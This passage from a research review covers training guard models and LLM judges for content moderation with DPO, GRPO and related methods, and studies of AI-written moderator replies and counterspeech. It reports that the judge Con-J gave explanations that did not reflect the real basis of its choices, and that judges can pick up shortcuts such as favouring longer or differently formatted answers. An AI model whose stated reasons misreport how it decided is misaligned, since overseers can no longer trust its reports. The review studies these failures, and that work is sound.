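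The finished BiasGuard was more accurate than its larger teacher on four of five datasets, even when the teacher had the same rules in its prompt. On the fifth, a collection of social media posts called SBIC, BiasGuard was 74.0 percent accurate with a false-alarm score of 13.2 percent, while the teacher was 93.6 percent accurate and raised no false alarms. BiasGuard had not trained on SBIC, so it may have fit the two datasets it did train on too closely.

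Disagreement between models can also reveal hard cases. Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *GuardTrace-VL*, built a guard that checks images, a chatbot's reasoning and its final answer. Three other models labelled each item as safe, potentially harmful or harmful. The researchers used the 4,625 items with unanimous votes for SFT and 4,950 items with two-to-one votes for DPO. In each DPO pair, they used an analysis from the majority as the chosen output and the minority's analysis as the rejected output. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningShield*, had earlier divided their data in a similar way to train a guard for text.

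GuardTrace-VL's average F1, weighted by the size of the four test sets, was 90.7 percent after SFT, 92.1 percent after DPO, and 93.1 percent after a second round of DPO. The second round used 726 items that the model still misjudged and 287 on which the three labelling models had given three different answers. For each of the 287, safety experts selected one correct analysis and one typical incorrect one.

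These expert selections come closer to evaluator preferences than any other pairs in this group of studies, but the experts were looking for the correct verdict. The second round also mixed their pairs with more than twice as many others, so its one-point gain is a poor measure of what the experts contributed. The first DPO round added thousands of items that SFT had never used, so it tested new data and a new method together.

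### Whose labels define the right answer

DPO on rollouts can only be as good as the labels, because the label decides which rollout wins. DT-Guard's labels come partly from GLM-5.1, a Chinese language model that the researchers used to relabel 1.9 million items from existing sources. If the model's safety verdict matched the original label, they kept the item without further checks. If it disagreed, they asked the model three more times. Experts reviewed the item when all three answers supported the change, and the researchers marked it "borderline" when the answers were split.

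This procedure probably removes many careless errors. But a mistake shared by GLM-5.1 and the original annotators still enters the training data, and GLM-5.1's uncertainty partly determines what counts as borderline. If GLM-5.1 was uncertain about the bicycle post, DT-Guard would learn that the post is borderline, even if every resident of the street found it insulting.

Three annotators re-examined the test items that GuardReasoner had got wrong, with its verdicts and explanations in front of them. After they corrected the labels, the 8-billion-parameter model's average F1 rose from 84.09 to 90.98 percent. The researchers take this as evidence that its explanations help people find labelling errors. But the annotators reviewed only GuardReasoner's mistakes, so the corrections were almost bound to favour it. On harmful prompts, its score rose by 8.8 points, compared with 3.3 for GPT-4o with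 step-by-step reasoning and 0.9 for Llama Guard 3. The annotators may also have changed some labels because they were persuaded by GuardReasoner's explanations.

If a fair share of the corrections were justified, the test labels contain many errors, and the training labels from the same sources probably do too. Some of GuardReasoner's preference pairs would then have the wrong output marked as chosen. The DPO gain of less than one point is also small compared with the shift of nearly seven points from relabelling.

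Six of GuardReasoner's 13 tests come from the same datasets as its training items, and they contain about two-thirds of the test items. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) therefore treats GuardReasoner's scores on three such datasets as results on familiar data. The overlap helps GuardReasoner against Llama Guard 3 much more than it helps DPO against SFT, because the SFT and DPO stages used the same sources. It is still unclear whether DPO's small gain would hold on unfamiliar data. DT-Guard's overlap is harder to assess because its researchers list the types of data they collected, such as jailbreaks and toxic text, without naming the datasets.

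Islam and colleagues also offer an alternative to DPO. Their guard, Arbiter, writes the strongest case for calling a prompt safe and the strongest case for calling it unsafe, then weighs the two and gives a verdict. It is trained with a form of SFT that gives the verdict more weight than the surrounding text. They trained three versions, each on a single dataset, and compared each with the 8-billion-parameter GuardReasoner, which has the same base model, on that dataset's test items. Arbiter scored higher on two datasets (87.2 to 83.1 and 82.3 to 74.8) and effectively tied on the third (89.1 to 89.0). Each version had the advantage of specialising in one dataset, but the results show that a guard can learn from opposing arguments without preference pairs.

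## Judges trained on human comparisons

Guard models learn from labels such as "harmful", while LLM judges often learn from evaluators' choices between two answers. Testing these judges can therefore show whether human comparisons can teach a model to judge, although comparing answers is a different task from moderating posts.

The evaluators compare answers and don't rate the judgements themselves. If an evaluator prefers answer B, every judgement that ends in "B" counts as right, even if its reasoning is poor. A script can then pair right judgements with wrong ones for DPO, as it would with safety labels.

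### Con-J

In *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a judge called Con-J this way. Qwen2-7B-Instruct, an open chat model, read a question and two answers, then wrote its reasons and its choice. It did this eight times for each question, and the researchers paired judgements that matched the evaluator's choice with judgements that did not. They also prompted the model twice more, once to favour the better answer and once to favour the worse one, which produced a pair even when all eight judgements agreed.

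DT-Guard's developers could not use DPO on items that their model always got wrong, and hints are one way to solve that problem. When Con-J was trained without the hinted pairs, its accuracy fell by 11 points on text creation, 8 on maths and 2 on code, though that version also trained on fewer pairs.

The training data contained about 120,000 comparisons for text creation, such as poems and headlines, and 50,000 each for maths and code. One evaluator made each choice and another checked it. The table shows the percentage of comparisons on which each judge agreed with the evaluators. Guessing would give about 50%.

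| Judge | Text creation | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B without training | 53.6 | 63.4 | 61.7 |
| SFT on right judgements | 54.6 | 64.2 | 63.5 |
| Reward model | 69.2 | 84.6 | 69.6 |
| Con-J (DPO) | 72.4 | 85.0 | 70.1 |
| GPT-4o without training | 55.6 | 74.8 | 68.1 |

SFT gained less than 2 points on every task, while DPO gained between 8 and 22. Con-J's loss included an SFT term, but its weight of one millionth is too small to explain the difference. Ye and colleagues point out that "answer 1 has logical errors, so answer 2 is better" is right for some questions, and the same sentence with the answers swapped is right for others. SFT may teach the model to write such sentences without teaching it when each one applies. In DPO, the rejected judgement shows the model which version was wrong for that question.

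The reward model in the table is in effect a classifier trained only on the evaluators' choices, without written reasons or DPO. Yet it came within half a point of Con-J on maths and code, and only the 3-point gap on text creation was statistically significant. Most of the improvement therefore came from the evaluators' choices, which a model could also learn without DPO. DPO let a judge that writes out its reasons learn from those choices too. *Learning LLM-as-a-Judge for Preference Alignment*, the republished version of the work (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025), described Con-J as outperforming the reward model, whereas the earlier abstract had called the two comparable.

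On text creation, GPT-4o was barely better than chance at predicting which poem or headline the evaluators would prefer, while a much smaller model learned to predict this fairly well from examples. This suggests that evaluators' choices can contain information a strong general model lacks. Some of what the smaller model learned may have been the taste of one company's evaluators.

Ye and colleagues trained a public version of Con-J on a different set of comparisons. This training raised the model's accuracy from 73.6 to 88.0 percent on the safety part of RewardBench, a widely used test for judges, but only from 67.2 to 68.4 percent on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety preferences.

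### Shortcuts in the training data

If the answers evaluators prefer tend to be longer, a judge can learn to pick the longer answer. Ye and colleagues planted shortcuts like this in their maths data, where the preferred answer was always correct and the other always wrong. In one version, GPT-4o padded the correct answers with a rephrasing that added no information. In another, it made correct answers more conversational and wrong ones more formal. The researchers varied the share of training pairs that contained the shortcut, then tested the judges on ordinary pairs and on pairs with the shortcut reversed.

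Con-J did better than the reward model after training on such data. A version of Con-J that gave only its choice, without reasons, matched the full version on ordinary pairs. On reversed pairs, where the shortcut was misleading, it did significantly worse than the full version once more than 20 percent of the training pairs had the formatting shortcut, or more than 33 percent had the padding.

Moderation models can learn similar shortcuts. In many datasets, slurs are a good predictor of hate speech, but a model that relies on them will miss hateful posts that contain none. Training on explanations might help, though Ye and colleagues tested only artificial shortcuts in maths.

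Training rewarded Con-J for making the right choice regardless of its explanation, and the reasons it gave were not always the real basis of its choices. With more training, GPT-4o rated Con-J's reasons as more correct but less consistent with its choices. In one example, Con-J rightly rejected the first answer, which contained an arithmetic error, but its explanation praised that answer as accurate and never mentioned the error.

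### SFR-Judge

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Judgement Preference Optimization*, a paper first posted in 2024, used 680,000 preference pairs. Their SFR-Judge models have 8, 12 and 70 billion parameters. They can compare two answers, rate a single answer from 1 to 5, or answer a yes/no question about it. The labels came partly from evaluators and partly from other models, and the researchers turned them into three kinds of pairs:

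- Critique pairs make up 70 percent. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters writes 20 critiques with verdicts for each item, and the label separates right from wrong.
- Verdict pairs make up 15 percent. They are critique pairs with the critique removed.
- Reconstruction pairs make up the other 15 percent. The judge sees a correct critique and has to work out what the original answer said. The real answer is the chosen output, and a smaller model's attempt is the rejected one.

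The researchers added SFT to the DPO loss because they considered the chosen outputs good enough to imitate:

$$L = -\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{|y_c|+|x|} - \log\sigma(m)$$

Here *m* is the DPO margin, and the bars denote length in tokens.

The researchers tested the judges on 13 benchmarks. Seven use comparisons, four use ratings and two use yes/no questions. Some cover safety, but none tests content moderation. On comparisons, the 8-billion-parameter judge averaged 80.9 percent and GPT-4o averaged 76.8 percent. The researchers ran most comparisons in both orders and reported the better run, which somewhat inflates every judge's score.

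They also trained versions of the smallest judge with parts of the method left out. The last column gives the correlation between the judge's ratings and the reference ratings.

| Training | Comparisons (%) | Yes/no questions (%) | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3 | 82.4 | 0.55 |
| SFT only | 73.2 | 82.8 | 0.66 |
| SFT and DPO, no verdict pairs | 76.3 | 84.3 | 0.68 |
| SFT and DPO, no reconstruction pairs | 80.3 | 84.8 | 0.70 |
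| SFT and DPO, all pairs | 80.9 | 85.4 | 0.68 |

Adding DPO to SFT removed 29 percent of the errors on comparisons but only 15 percent of those on yes/no questions. In the yes/no tasks, the judge decides whether a document supports a claim or whether an answer meets a stated requirement. These tasks resemble moderation more closely than the comparisons do, so DPO would probably remove less than 29 percent of a moderator's errors.

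Removing the verdict pairs lowered accuracy on comparisons by 4.6 points, more than their share of the data would suggest, even though the judge still wrote critiques in the test. Wang and colleagues explain that only a few tokens in a long critique determine the verdict, so much of the training signal goes to the wording around them. In the Indian experiment, pairs of bare labels added nothing after SFT on the same kind of labels. Such pairs may be more useful as a supplement to written explanations.

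The quality of the rejected critiques also affected accuracy. In an earlier experiment, the researchers took them from an 8-billion-parameter model instead of the 70-billion-parameter one, which made them easier to tell from the chosen critiques. Accuracy was 1.3 points lower on comparisons and 0.9 points lower on yes/no questions.

### Answer order and formatting

Many judges change their choice when the two answers swap places. On average, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model chose the same answer in both orders about 72 percent of the time, and the SFR-Judge trained from it did so 89 percent of the time.

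Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *FairJudge*, used DPO to counter such biases. They varied the order, length or formatting of answers without changing the meaning. Each preference pair was meant to match a chosen judgement unaffected by the change with a rejected one that showed the bias. A stronger judge model wrote the chosen judgements, and the model in training or a weaker one wrote the rejected ones. DPO here teaches the model to agree with the stronger judge, so any bias that judge has can pass into the training data.

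FairJudge also went through SFT before DPO and reinforcement learning after it. When the researchers left out DPO, agreement with human evaluators on one test set fell from 76.8 to 75.7 percent. On their own benchmark, macro-F1 fell much further, from 67.6 to 59.6 percent, but that benchmark came from the same process as the training data. These scores measure overall agreement rather than sensitivity to order or formatting, so they don't show whether DPO reduced either bias.

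### Rewarding the right verdict

Reinforcement learning has since become the dominant way to train judges, according to Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, a paper from September. The usual version needs no reward model. The judge writes several judgements of the same two answers, and a script gives each a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the label and 0 if it does not. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then compares each reward with the others in its group:

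$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

Training makes judgements with a positive *A* more likely and those with a negative *A* less likely. If three of four judgements are right, *A* is 0.58 for each right one and −1.73 for the wrong one. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every *A* is zero and the item provides no training signal. Such an item would not produce a DPO pair either.

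When GRPO samples one right and one wrong judgement, it gives them values of +1 and −1. Leaving aside adjustments for length, the first update pushes the model in the same direction as DPO would with that pair. The methods differ more as training continues, because GRPO keeps sampling new judgements while DPO's pairs are usually fixed.

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *J4R*, compared the methods on an existing judge, CompassJudger-7B. They trained it on about 10,000 pairs of answers to maths and logic questions, with one correct answer in each pair. The table gives percentage accuracy on two tests of judging such reasoning. A judge scored on a pair only if it was right with the answers shown in both orders, so guessing would give about 25%.

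| Training | JudgeBench | ReasoningJudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1 | 37.7 |
| SFT | 42.9 | 33.0 |
| DPO | 46.6 | 38.8 |
| GRPO | 52.0 | 41.3 |
| GRPO with both orders in each group | 56.9 | 45.0 |

SFT made the judge worse, and DPO made little difference. DPO's drop on JudgeBench was only nine of 350 items and may be due to chance. GRPO improved both scores. The best version of GRPO put judgements of both answer orders in the same group, which favoured judgements that held up when the order was reversed.

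The comparison does not isolate the algorithm, however, because SFT and DPO used judgements from a larger Llama model, while GRPO used the judge's own. Xu and colleagues suspect that imitating another model caused the poor results. Training the judge with DPO on its own judgements, as in Con-J, would have made the comparison fairer.

FairJudge's ablation allows another comparison, because the researchers removed DPO and reinforcement learning in turn. The scores are macro-F1 in percent.

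| Test set | SFT and DPO | SFT and GRPO | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| PandaLM (human labels) | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 |
| JudgeLM | 64.0 | 66.1 | 66.8 |
| FairJudge's own benchmark | 59.7 | 59.6 | 67.6 |

GRPO was ahead on two test sets and level on the third, but the judge trained with both stages was best on all three. The stages differed in their data and aims, and those differences, rather than the algorithms, may explain why combining them helped.

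Developers of guard models also use verdict rewards. *GuardReasoner-Omni* describes a guard for text, images, video and audio that is trained with SFT and then with GRPO on items the model finds hard. GRPO rewards correct verdicts on the prompt and the answer, as well as concise reasoning. The guard in *ProGuard* (2025) skips SFT, on the grounds that copying a teacher's reasoning limits the variety of the model's writing. Comparing these guards' scores with those of GuardReasoner or DT-Guard, which used DPO, would not show which method is better, because the models and data also differ.

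### What the verdict reward discards

Evaluators often write down why they prefer an answer, and a reward based only on the verdict ignores those reasons. It also gives every token in a judgement the same credit. Hong and colleagues distinguish two parts of a judge's task, choosing the right criteria and applying them carefully. The criterion is obvious for a maths problem, but a judge of a chat answer can reach the wrong verdict by carefully applying the wrong criterion. The reward does not show whether the mistake was in choosing the criterion or applying it.

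DPO on right and wrong judgements has the same limitation. One moderator might call the bicycle post unsafe because it mentions a border, and another because it hints at theft. Both verdicts are right, so both earn the full reward, and either explanation could be the chosen output in a DPO pair. But the first moderator would also flag harmless posts about customs queues.

Hong and colleagues trained a model on a public dataset in which evaluators had explained each choice in a sentence or two. They ran the model with and without the explanation in its prompt, and trained it to give the same next-token probabilities without the explanation as with it. To discourage the model from memorising particular phrases, they skipped the 70 percent of positions where the explanation made the model's prediction most certain.

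With a 30-billion-parameter model, learning from reasons scored higher than reinforcement learning on chat answers (80.5 versus 74.1 percent) and factuality (79.2 versus 71.8 percent), but lower on one of the two maths tests (84.2 versus 87.4 percent). On safety, the same model scored 4 points lower than with reinforcement learning on one test and 1 point higher on another, while a 4-billion-parameter model scored 5 points higher on the first and the same on the second. Hong and colleagues did not test DPO, so their results do not show how it compares with learning from reasons. The results do suggest that an evaluator's reasons contain useful information beyond the choice itself, at least where criteria are open to argument.

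### Better is not the same as acceptable

A judge picks the better of two answers, while a moderator decides whether to flag a single item. Suppose a user shows a chatbot a post about bicycles and asks for ten more like it. Reply A contains all ten, and reply B contains two and then changes the subject. Each reply gets a harm score, and the difference between the scores determines the probability that the judge prefers one reply to the other, as in the Bradley-Terry formula. A moderator flags any reply with a score above zero.

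| Score of A | Score of B | Chance that A looks more harmful | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 88% | Both unsafe |
| 1 | −1 | 88% | A unsafe, B safe |
| −1 | −3 | 88% | Both safe |

All three rows predict the same comparison, so a model can't learn which row is true from comparisons between these replies, however many it sees. If evaluators compare only answers to the same request, the scores can also shift by a different amount for each request without changing the predictions. Comparing items from different requests would put them all in one order, but someone would still have to decide where in that order violations begin. That is a matter for the platform's policy, and a model can learn it only from the policy or from labelled items.

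A model's ratings of individual answers often disagree with its comparisons of the same answers. Yang and colleagues had models do both and checked whether the results matched. They matched 65.5 percent of the time for FairJudge, which was trained for this kind of consistency, and 60.6 percent for the model it started from. For seven other models, the rate was between 46 and 54 percent. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, gave two rewritten sentences 6 and 8 points, then called them a tie when comparing them.

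Wang and colleagues found a similar gap when they gave yes/no questions to judges trained for other tasks. Auto-J, a judge with 13 billion parameters, scored 65.6 percent on comparisons but only 43.9 percent on yes/no questions. A Llama model with no judge training scored 82.4 percent on the yes/no questions. A score below 50 percent suggests that Auto-J also had trouble with the answer format. SFR-Judge avoided the problem because its training included yes/no labels as well as comparisons, and some of those labels marked whether a chatbot's answer was harmful.

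Showing a model wrong judgements beside right ones probably helps moderators too, since SMARTER found that it helped with toxic posts, but the benefit is typically smaller. Con-J beat SFT by 7 to 21 points, but it started from a model that was close to guessing on some tasks. Guard models were already fairly accurate after SFT and typically gained only a point or so. Mixing bare verdicts with explanations and choosing plausible wrong judgements are also worth trying, because neither depends on having two answers to compare.

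Protection against bias from answer order does little for a moderator that reads one post at a time. Accuracy on comparisons is also a poor guide to false alarms, because researchers usually make each of the two answers correct equally often, while most posts on a platform break no rule. If 1 post in 100 is a violation and a moderator correctly classifies 90 percent of both violations and acceptable posts, only about 8 percent of the posts it flags will be violations.

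Training on comparisons suits moderation best when the task doesn't require a cutoff between allowed and prohibited content, such as choosing between two explanations of the same verdict or two replies to a post's author.

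## Moderators that write replies: what evaluators prefer

A moderator can reach the correct verdict on the bicycle post and still not know what to write to its author, so evaluator preferences should help more with replies than with verdicts. Researchers have measured these preferences in several ways but have hardly begun to train models on them.

### Rating one reply at a time

*It Is Not Only the Negative that Deserves Attention!* (Jundi, Vecchi and colleagues, 2025) compared professional moderators with a language model at helping a discussion along, for example by asking a user to explain a point or inviting others to join in. The professionals had worked on Regulation Room, a website where the public discussed proposed US regulations. The researchers turned the site's moderator guidelines into a prompt for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and had it answer the same comments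 as the professionals. The researchers left out replies that dealt with bad behaviour, so the results apply less directly to someone like the author of the bicycle post.

Paid annotators rated 400 replies, with five annotators for each. They answered 13 questions about each reply, including whether it fitted the comment, whether it was neutral, clear, curious or encouraging, and how good it was overall. The table gives the average overall score on a scale from 0 to 1.

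| Replies | Number | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals, on Regulation Room | 100 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3, to the same comments | 100 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3, to comments the professionals had left alone | 50 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3, to comments from a debating forum on Reddit | 150 | 0.78 |

The generated replies scored significantly better than the professionals' on every property, including bias, where a lower score is better. But in this part of the study, different annotators rated the two replies to each comment, so nobody compared them directly. The generated replies were also 37 percent longer, averaging 361 characters (judging by the published examples) against 263. Jundi and colleagues think the extra length may have made them sound more detailed. DPO already tends to lengthen a model's outputs, and training on ratings like these could lengthen them further.

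The annotators may have rewarded good form more than good content. The overall score correlated with how well the reply addressed problems in the comment at 0.72 for professionals' replies, but only 0.57 for generated ones. The worst-rated generated reply, at 0.5, answered a comment about the price of watching *Game of Thrones* by asking why people might pirate the show. It still scored 0.75 for encouragement. The worst-rated professional reply, at 0.2, answered a user who had dismissed most food allergies as parents' paranoia. The moderator's one-sentence request for data on peanut allergies was relevant but curt.

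The score of 0.79 for replies to comments that professionals had left alone also needs careful interpretation, because annotators liked these replies but did not judge whether a reply was needed. *To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate* (2026) had language models make that separate judgement on a scale from 1 to 5. A preference pair made of two replies leaves out the option of saying nothing, so a moderator trained only on such pairs would not learn when to stay out of a discussion.

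Annotators agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict. After the researchers reduced each rating to high or low, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.159 overall, 0.125 for the professionals' replies and 0.056 for the generated ones. Part of the reason may be that most ratings of generated replies were high. If 90 percent were, two ratings drawn at random would differ 18 percent of the time, and an alpha of 0.056 would mean that annotators differed 17 percent of the time. They would agree on about five replies out of six, but their ratings would provide almost no information about which generated replies were better, and preference training needs that information.

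### Comparing two replies directly

Jundi and colleagues suspected that form had driven the ratings, so they ran a second study. Annotators saw a comment with both the professional's reply and the generated one, in random order, and could choose either, both or neither. Three annotators judged each of 100 pairs. They chose only the professional's reply in 43 percent of cases, only the generated reply in 41 percent, both in 15 percent and neither in 1 percent.

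The large lead of the generated replies had disappeared. The researchers report that annotators preferred the professionals slightly but significantly. But a two-point gap on 200 or 300 choices would normally be well within chance, so it is safer to read the result as a draw.

Even the draw depends on the researchers' decision to discard an annotator who had chosen the generated reply in 98 of the 100 pairs. Because the order was random, this person can't have been clicking on the same side every time, and Jundi and colleagues suggest that the annotator chose based on surface features. If they had kept this annotator, the generated replies would have received between 55 and 60 percent of all choices and the professionals' replies between 29 and 33 percent, depending on whether someone else had taken the vacant place. The choices alone don't show whether the annotator was inattentive to content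 or liked the way language models write.

Developers could build preference pairs from either the ratings or the direct comparisons, and the resulting models would differ greatly. If they marked the higher-rated reply in each pair as chosen, the generated reply would win about 69 percent of the time, assuming the scores follow roughly bell-shaped curves with the published averages and spreads. In the direct comparisons, it won 49 percent of the time, excluding ties.

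DPO magnifies this difference. If we treat the professional and generated styles as two possible outputs and set beta to 0.1, an ideal DPO model trained on pairs from the ratings would raise the odds of the generated style over the professional one by a factor of more than 2,000. Trained on the direct comparisons, it would instead raise the odds of the professional style, by a factor of only 1.6. These figures are rough, but they show that how researchers ask evaluators for their preferences can matter more than any setting of the training method.

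Direct comparison seems better than ratings at exposing a reply that sounds friendly but misses the point, because the other reply shows what the moderator could have said. But ratings come closer to the commenter's situation, since a commenter receives one reply and never sees the alternative. Jundi and colleagues similarly argue that surface features matter because they also affect how users perceive a moderator.

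### Imitating the professionals

The same researchers tried to improve the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 with SFT on 340 professional replies. Annotators then compared the fine-tuned model's replies with the original's. They preferred the original model 49.7 percent of the time and the fine-tuned one 15.7 percent of the time. They liked both in 24.3 percent of cases and neither in 10.3 percent.

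Jundi and colleagues attribute this to the small amount of data. That is plausible, but the size of the loss is surprising because annotators had liked the professionals' replies about as much as the generated ones. The model may have learned to be as brief as a professional without learning to find the weak point in a comment. *In-Browser Human-AI Co-Writing for Counterspeech* (2026) notes that prompting large models has also worked better than fine-tuning smaller ones in some studies of replies to hate speech.

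The researchers could have used the annotators' choices for DPO, but they changed the prompt instead. When the prompt included a series of steps for the model to go through before writing, its average score rose from 0.81 to 0.88. These scores came from a small Llama model acting as judge, and no annotator checked the improvement. On replies that people had also rated, the judge's average error was 0.10 for generated replies to Regulation Room comments and 0.17 for professionals' replies. If such a judge replaced evaluators in building preference pairs, it would be less reliable on human-written replies.

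### The moderated person and the observer

The annotators in these studies read replies addressed to other people. An earlier paper, *Can Language Model Moderators Improve the Health of Online Discourse?* (Cho, Liu and colleagues, 2023, revised 2024), also asked recipients what they thought.

For safety, the researchers did not use real offenders. They took 20 heated conversations from Reddit and asked each participant to play the user whose comment had caused trouble. A chatbot acted as the moderator, and the two exchanged three messages each. Participants then rated four things on a scale from 0 to 4:

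- whether the moderator had made them more cooperative
- whether it had made them more respectful
- whether it had been fair
- whether its suggestions had been specific

Cho and colleagues tested five moderators. Two used Cosmo-XL, a dialogue model trained to encourage considerate behaviour. The other three were GPT-4 with different prompts: a plain instruction to moderate, an instruction to use nonviolent communication, and a longer prompt based on the Socratic questioning that therapists use in cognitive behavioural therapy. All three versions of GPT-4 beat both versions of Cosmo-XL on all four measures, and the Socratic prompt scored highest on each. It was significantly ahead of every other moderator on fairness and specificity, but not on cooperation and respect. Each moderator received only about 36 ratings.

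Four other participants then read each finished conversation and answered the same questions about the moderated user. Their ratings of fairness and specificity were close to those of the people who had taken part. But they scored all three GPT-4 moderators significantly lower on cooperation and respect, seeing less change in the moderated user than the person playing that user had reported.

Cho and colleagues conclude that a moderated person can be more affected than their words show, and that observers' ratings therefore can't measure how well a moderator works. Another explanation is that participants were being polite to the researchers, or imagined a change in a fictional character. Politeness can't be the full explanation, though, because participants rated Cosmo-XL lower than observers did. Arguing with a clumsy chatbot may be more annoying than reading the argument afterwards.

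Participants who liked the user they were playing also reported more change, with correlations of 0.37 for both cooperation and respect. The researchers had expected the opposite, that people would be more stubborn in defending a character they liked. Real users presumably like themselves and agree with their own views, but they may also have more to lose by backing down, so it is hard to say in which direction role play distorts the results.

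The gap matters for preference training because almost all evaluators are observers. Observers seem able to judge whether a reply is fair and specific, so a model could learn those qualities from their choices. Their choices are a poor guide to which reply will change the author's behaviour. An LLM judge probably has the same weakness. When Cho and colleagues had GPT-4 answer the survey, its ratings correlated more closely with the observers' than with the participants' on all four measures. For specificity, the correlation was 0.60 with observers and 0.50 with participants. GPT-4 also rated Cosmo-XL too highly.

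Other people's reactions to a reply matter as well as the author's. Under the bicycle post, the new neighbours might want a firm public answer, other residents might want to see which remarks the page allows, and the author might listen only to a gentle message. *Understanding Counterspeech for Online Harm Mitigation* (2023), a review of research on replies to hate speech, reports that in some studies the people who received replies posted less hate, and bystanders and targets felt empowered, while in others replies provoked more hate. The results depended on the speaker, the target, the strategy and what the researchers measured. Developers who collect preference pairs therefore have to decide whom a reply is for before they choose their evaluators.

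### What authors do afterwards

Cho and colleagues showed that chatbots could give fair and specific feedback but struggled to make people more cooperative or respectful. *Evaluation and Facilitation of Online Discussions in the LLM Era* (2025), a survey of the field, draws the same conclusion from their work. Two later experiments studied the question with real users and measured their behavior rather than their self-reports.

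Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024), in *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*, studied 2,664 people who had posted hateful content on X. Counterspeech is a direct reply that challenges a hateful post or asks its author to reconsider. The researchers randomly assigned each person to receive one of four kinds of reply or to a control group that got no reply. Two kinds were generic messages written in advance, and two were messages that Llama 3 tailored to the post. In each pair, one kind appealed to empathy and the other warned of consequences, such as damage to the person's reputation.

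Over the next two weeks, the researchers recorded whether the authors deleted their posts, how many more hateful posts they wrote and whether their language became less toxic. The generic warning significantly reduced hate speech. The tailored replies did not work and may have made matters worse.

Evaluators would have had trouble predicting that generated and human-written warnings would have different effects. Before the experiment, Bär and colleagues surveyed 500 people, who recognised both kinds as warnings equally often, though recognising a warning is not the same as preferring it. The researchers mention that people may spot tailored messages as machine-written more easily, which could make the messages less effective.

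Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, asked observers to rate replies and reached a more favourable view of tailoring. They tried 36 ways of giving Llama 2, an older open model, information about the community, the conversation and the author. Crowdworkers found replies more suitable and persuasive when the prompt included earlier messages from the conversation and some of the author's previous posts. Several other kinds of tailoring lowered the ratings. Common automatic measures of text quality did not match these human judgements well.

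The two results don't directly contradict each other, because the studies used different models, platforms and strategies. But Cima and colleagues measured how persuasive a reply seemed to people who were not its target. A moderator trained on those ratings would learn to tailor its replies in ways observers liked, but might still do worse on X than a stock warning.

In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied people whose toxic comments had been removed from seven large Reddit communities. With the moderators' consent, they invited these people to chat privately with a bot based on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The 893 people who agreed were randomly assigned to a bot or to a control group that had no conversation.

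In the first wave, the bots asked about the removed comment, and many participants found them condescending. For the second wave, the researchers made the bots more casual and had them ask about online behaviour in general, and the conversations went much better.

| | First wave | Second wave |
|---|---|---|
| Invited users who agreed to take part | 20% | 9% |
| Conversations with some self-reflection | 12% | 34% |
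| Conversations with some hostility | 29% | 11% |

Some of the improvement may have come from the users rather than the bots, because the invitation had also changed and fewer users accepted it. Still, several participants admitted fault, asked for advice or thanked the bot. Anyone comparing transcripts would probably have preferred the second wave, and training a model on those choices with DPO would have moved it towards the second wave's style.

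In both waves, Foote and colleagues found no significant difference from the control groups over four weeks in toxicity, in further removals by moderators or in how much people posted. Pooling all the bots did not change the result. Participants who had reflected on their behaviour did not improve more than those who had not. The researchers suggest that the most receptive people may rarely have posted toxic comments, which would leave little to improve. Participants may also have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. A small effect could have gone unnoticed because the participants were spread over seven groups.

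The models in both field experiments are far weaker than those of late 2026, and newer ones might do better. Preference training would still have a problem, because evaluators who read a transcript can judge whether the conversation was pleasant but not whether it led to better behaviour.

### Counterspeech trained with DPO

Researchers have trained models to write counterspeech with DPO, but the preference pairs did not come from evaluators. Wadhwa, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Northeastern Uni at Multilingual Counterspeech Generation*, described what they believed was the first such system. They built it for a competition in which each hateful message came with background facts and a reference reply, in English, Basque, Italian and Spanish. The training data contained 396 examples per language.

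The reference reply was the chosen output. For the rejected output, the researchers had GPT-4o write one or two sentences supporting the hateful message. For the bicycle post, the chosen output might ask the author to think of the new neighbours, and the rejected one might add that newcomers do steal. The paper describes this as alignment with human preferences, although nobody compared two replies and picked the one they preferred.

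Such a pair shows the model which side to take, which it had already learned from SFT on the reference replies. It doesn't show which of two attempts at counterspeech is better. The model can reduce its DPO loss by making hateful sentences even less likely, without writing better replies. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that their simple prompt limited the variety of the rejected outputs.

After SFT, they applied DPO to two versions of Llama 3. On validation data, DPO improved the base model somewhat and made the chat version worse, so they entered only the base model with DPO. The table compares it with the same model after SFT alone. The scores come from JudgeLM, an LLM judge, and higher is better.

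| Language | Score, SFT | Score, SFT and DPO | Length, SFT | Length, SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 965.5 | 1191.0 | 30.4 | 43.0 |
| Basque | 1107.5 | 1145.0 | 24.8 | 29.6 |
| Italian | 830.0 | 1004.0 | 32.0 | 40.7 |
| Spanish | 894.5 | 873.0 | 35.1 | 43.8 |

The judge gave the DPO model higher scores in three languages and a lower score in Spanish. Overlap with the reference replies also rose in three languages and fell slightly in Spanish. The chat version with SFT alone beat the DPO model on the judge's score in Basque and on one measure of overlap in English, although the researchers write that the DPO model was best on all measures.

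The replies also became 19 to 41 percent longer. English had the largest increases in both length and score. Since LLM judges tend to favour long answers, some of the gain in score may reflect length. The DPO model had also trained for another 80 passes over the data, at a higher learning rate than in SFT, although DPO normally needs a much lower one. The researchers did not report a model that had continued SFT for as long.

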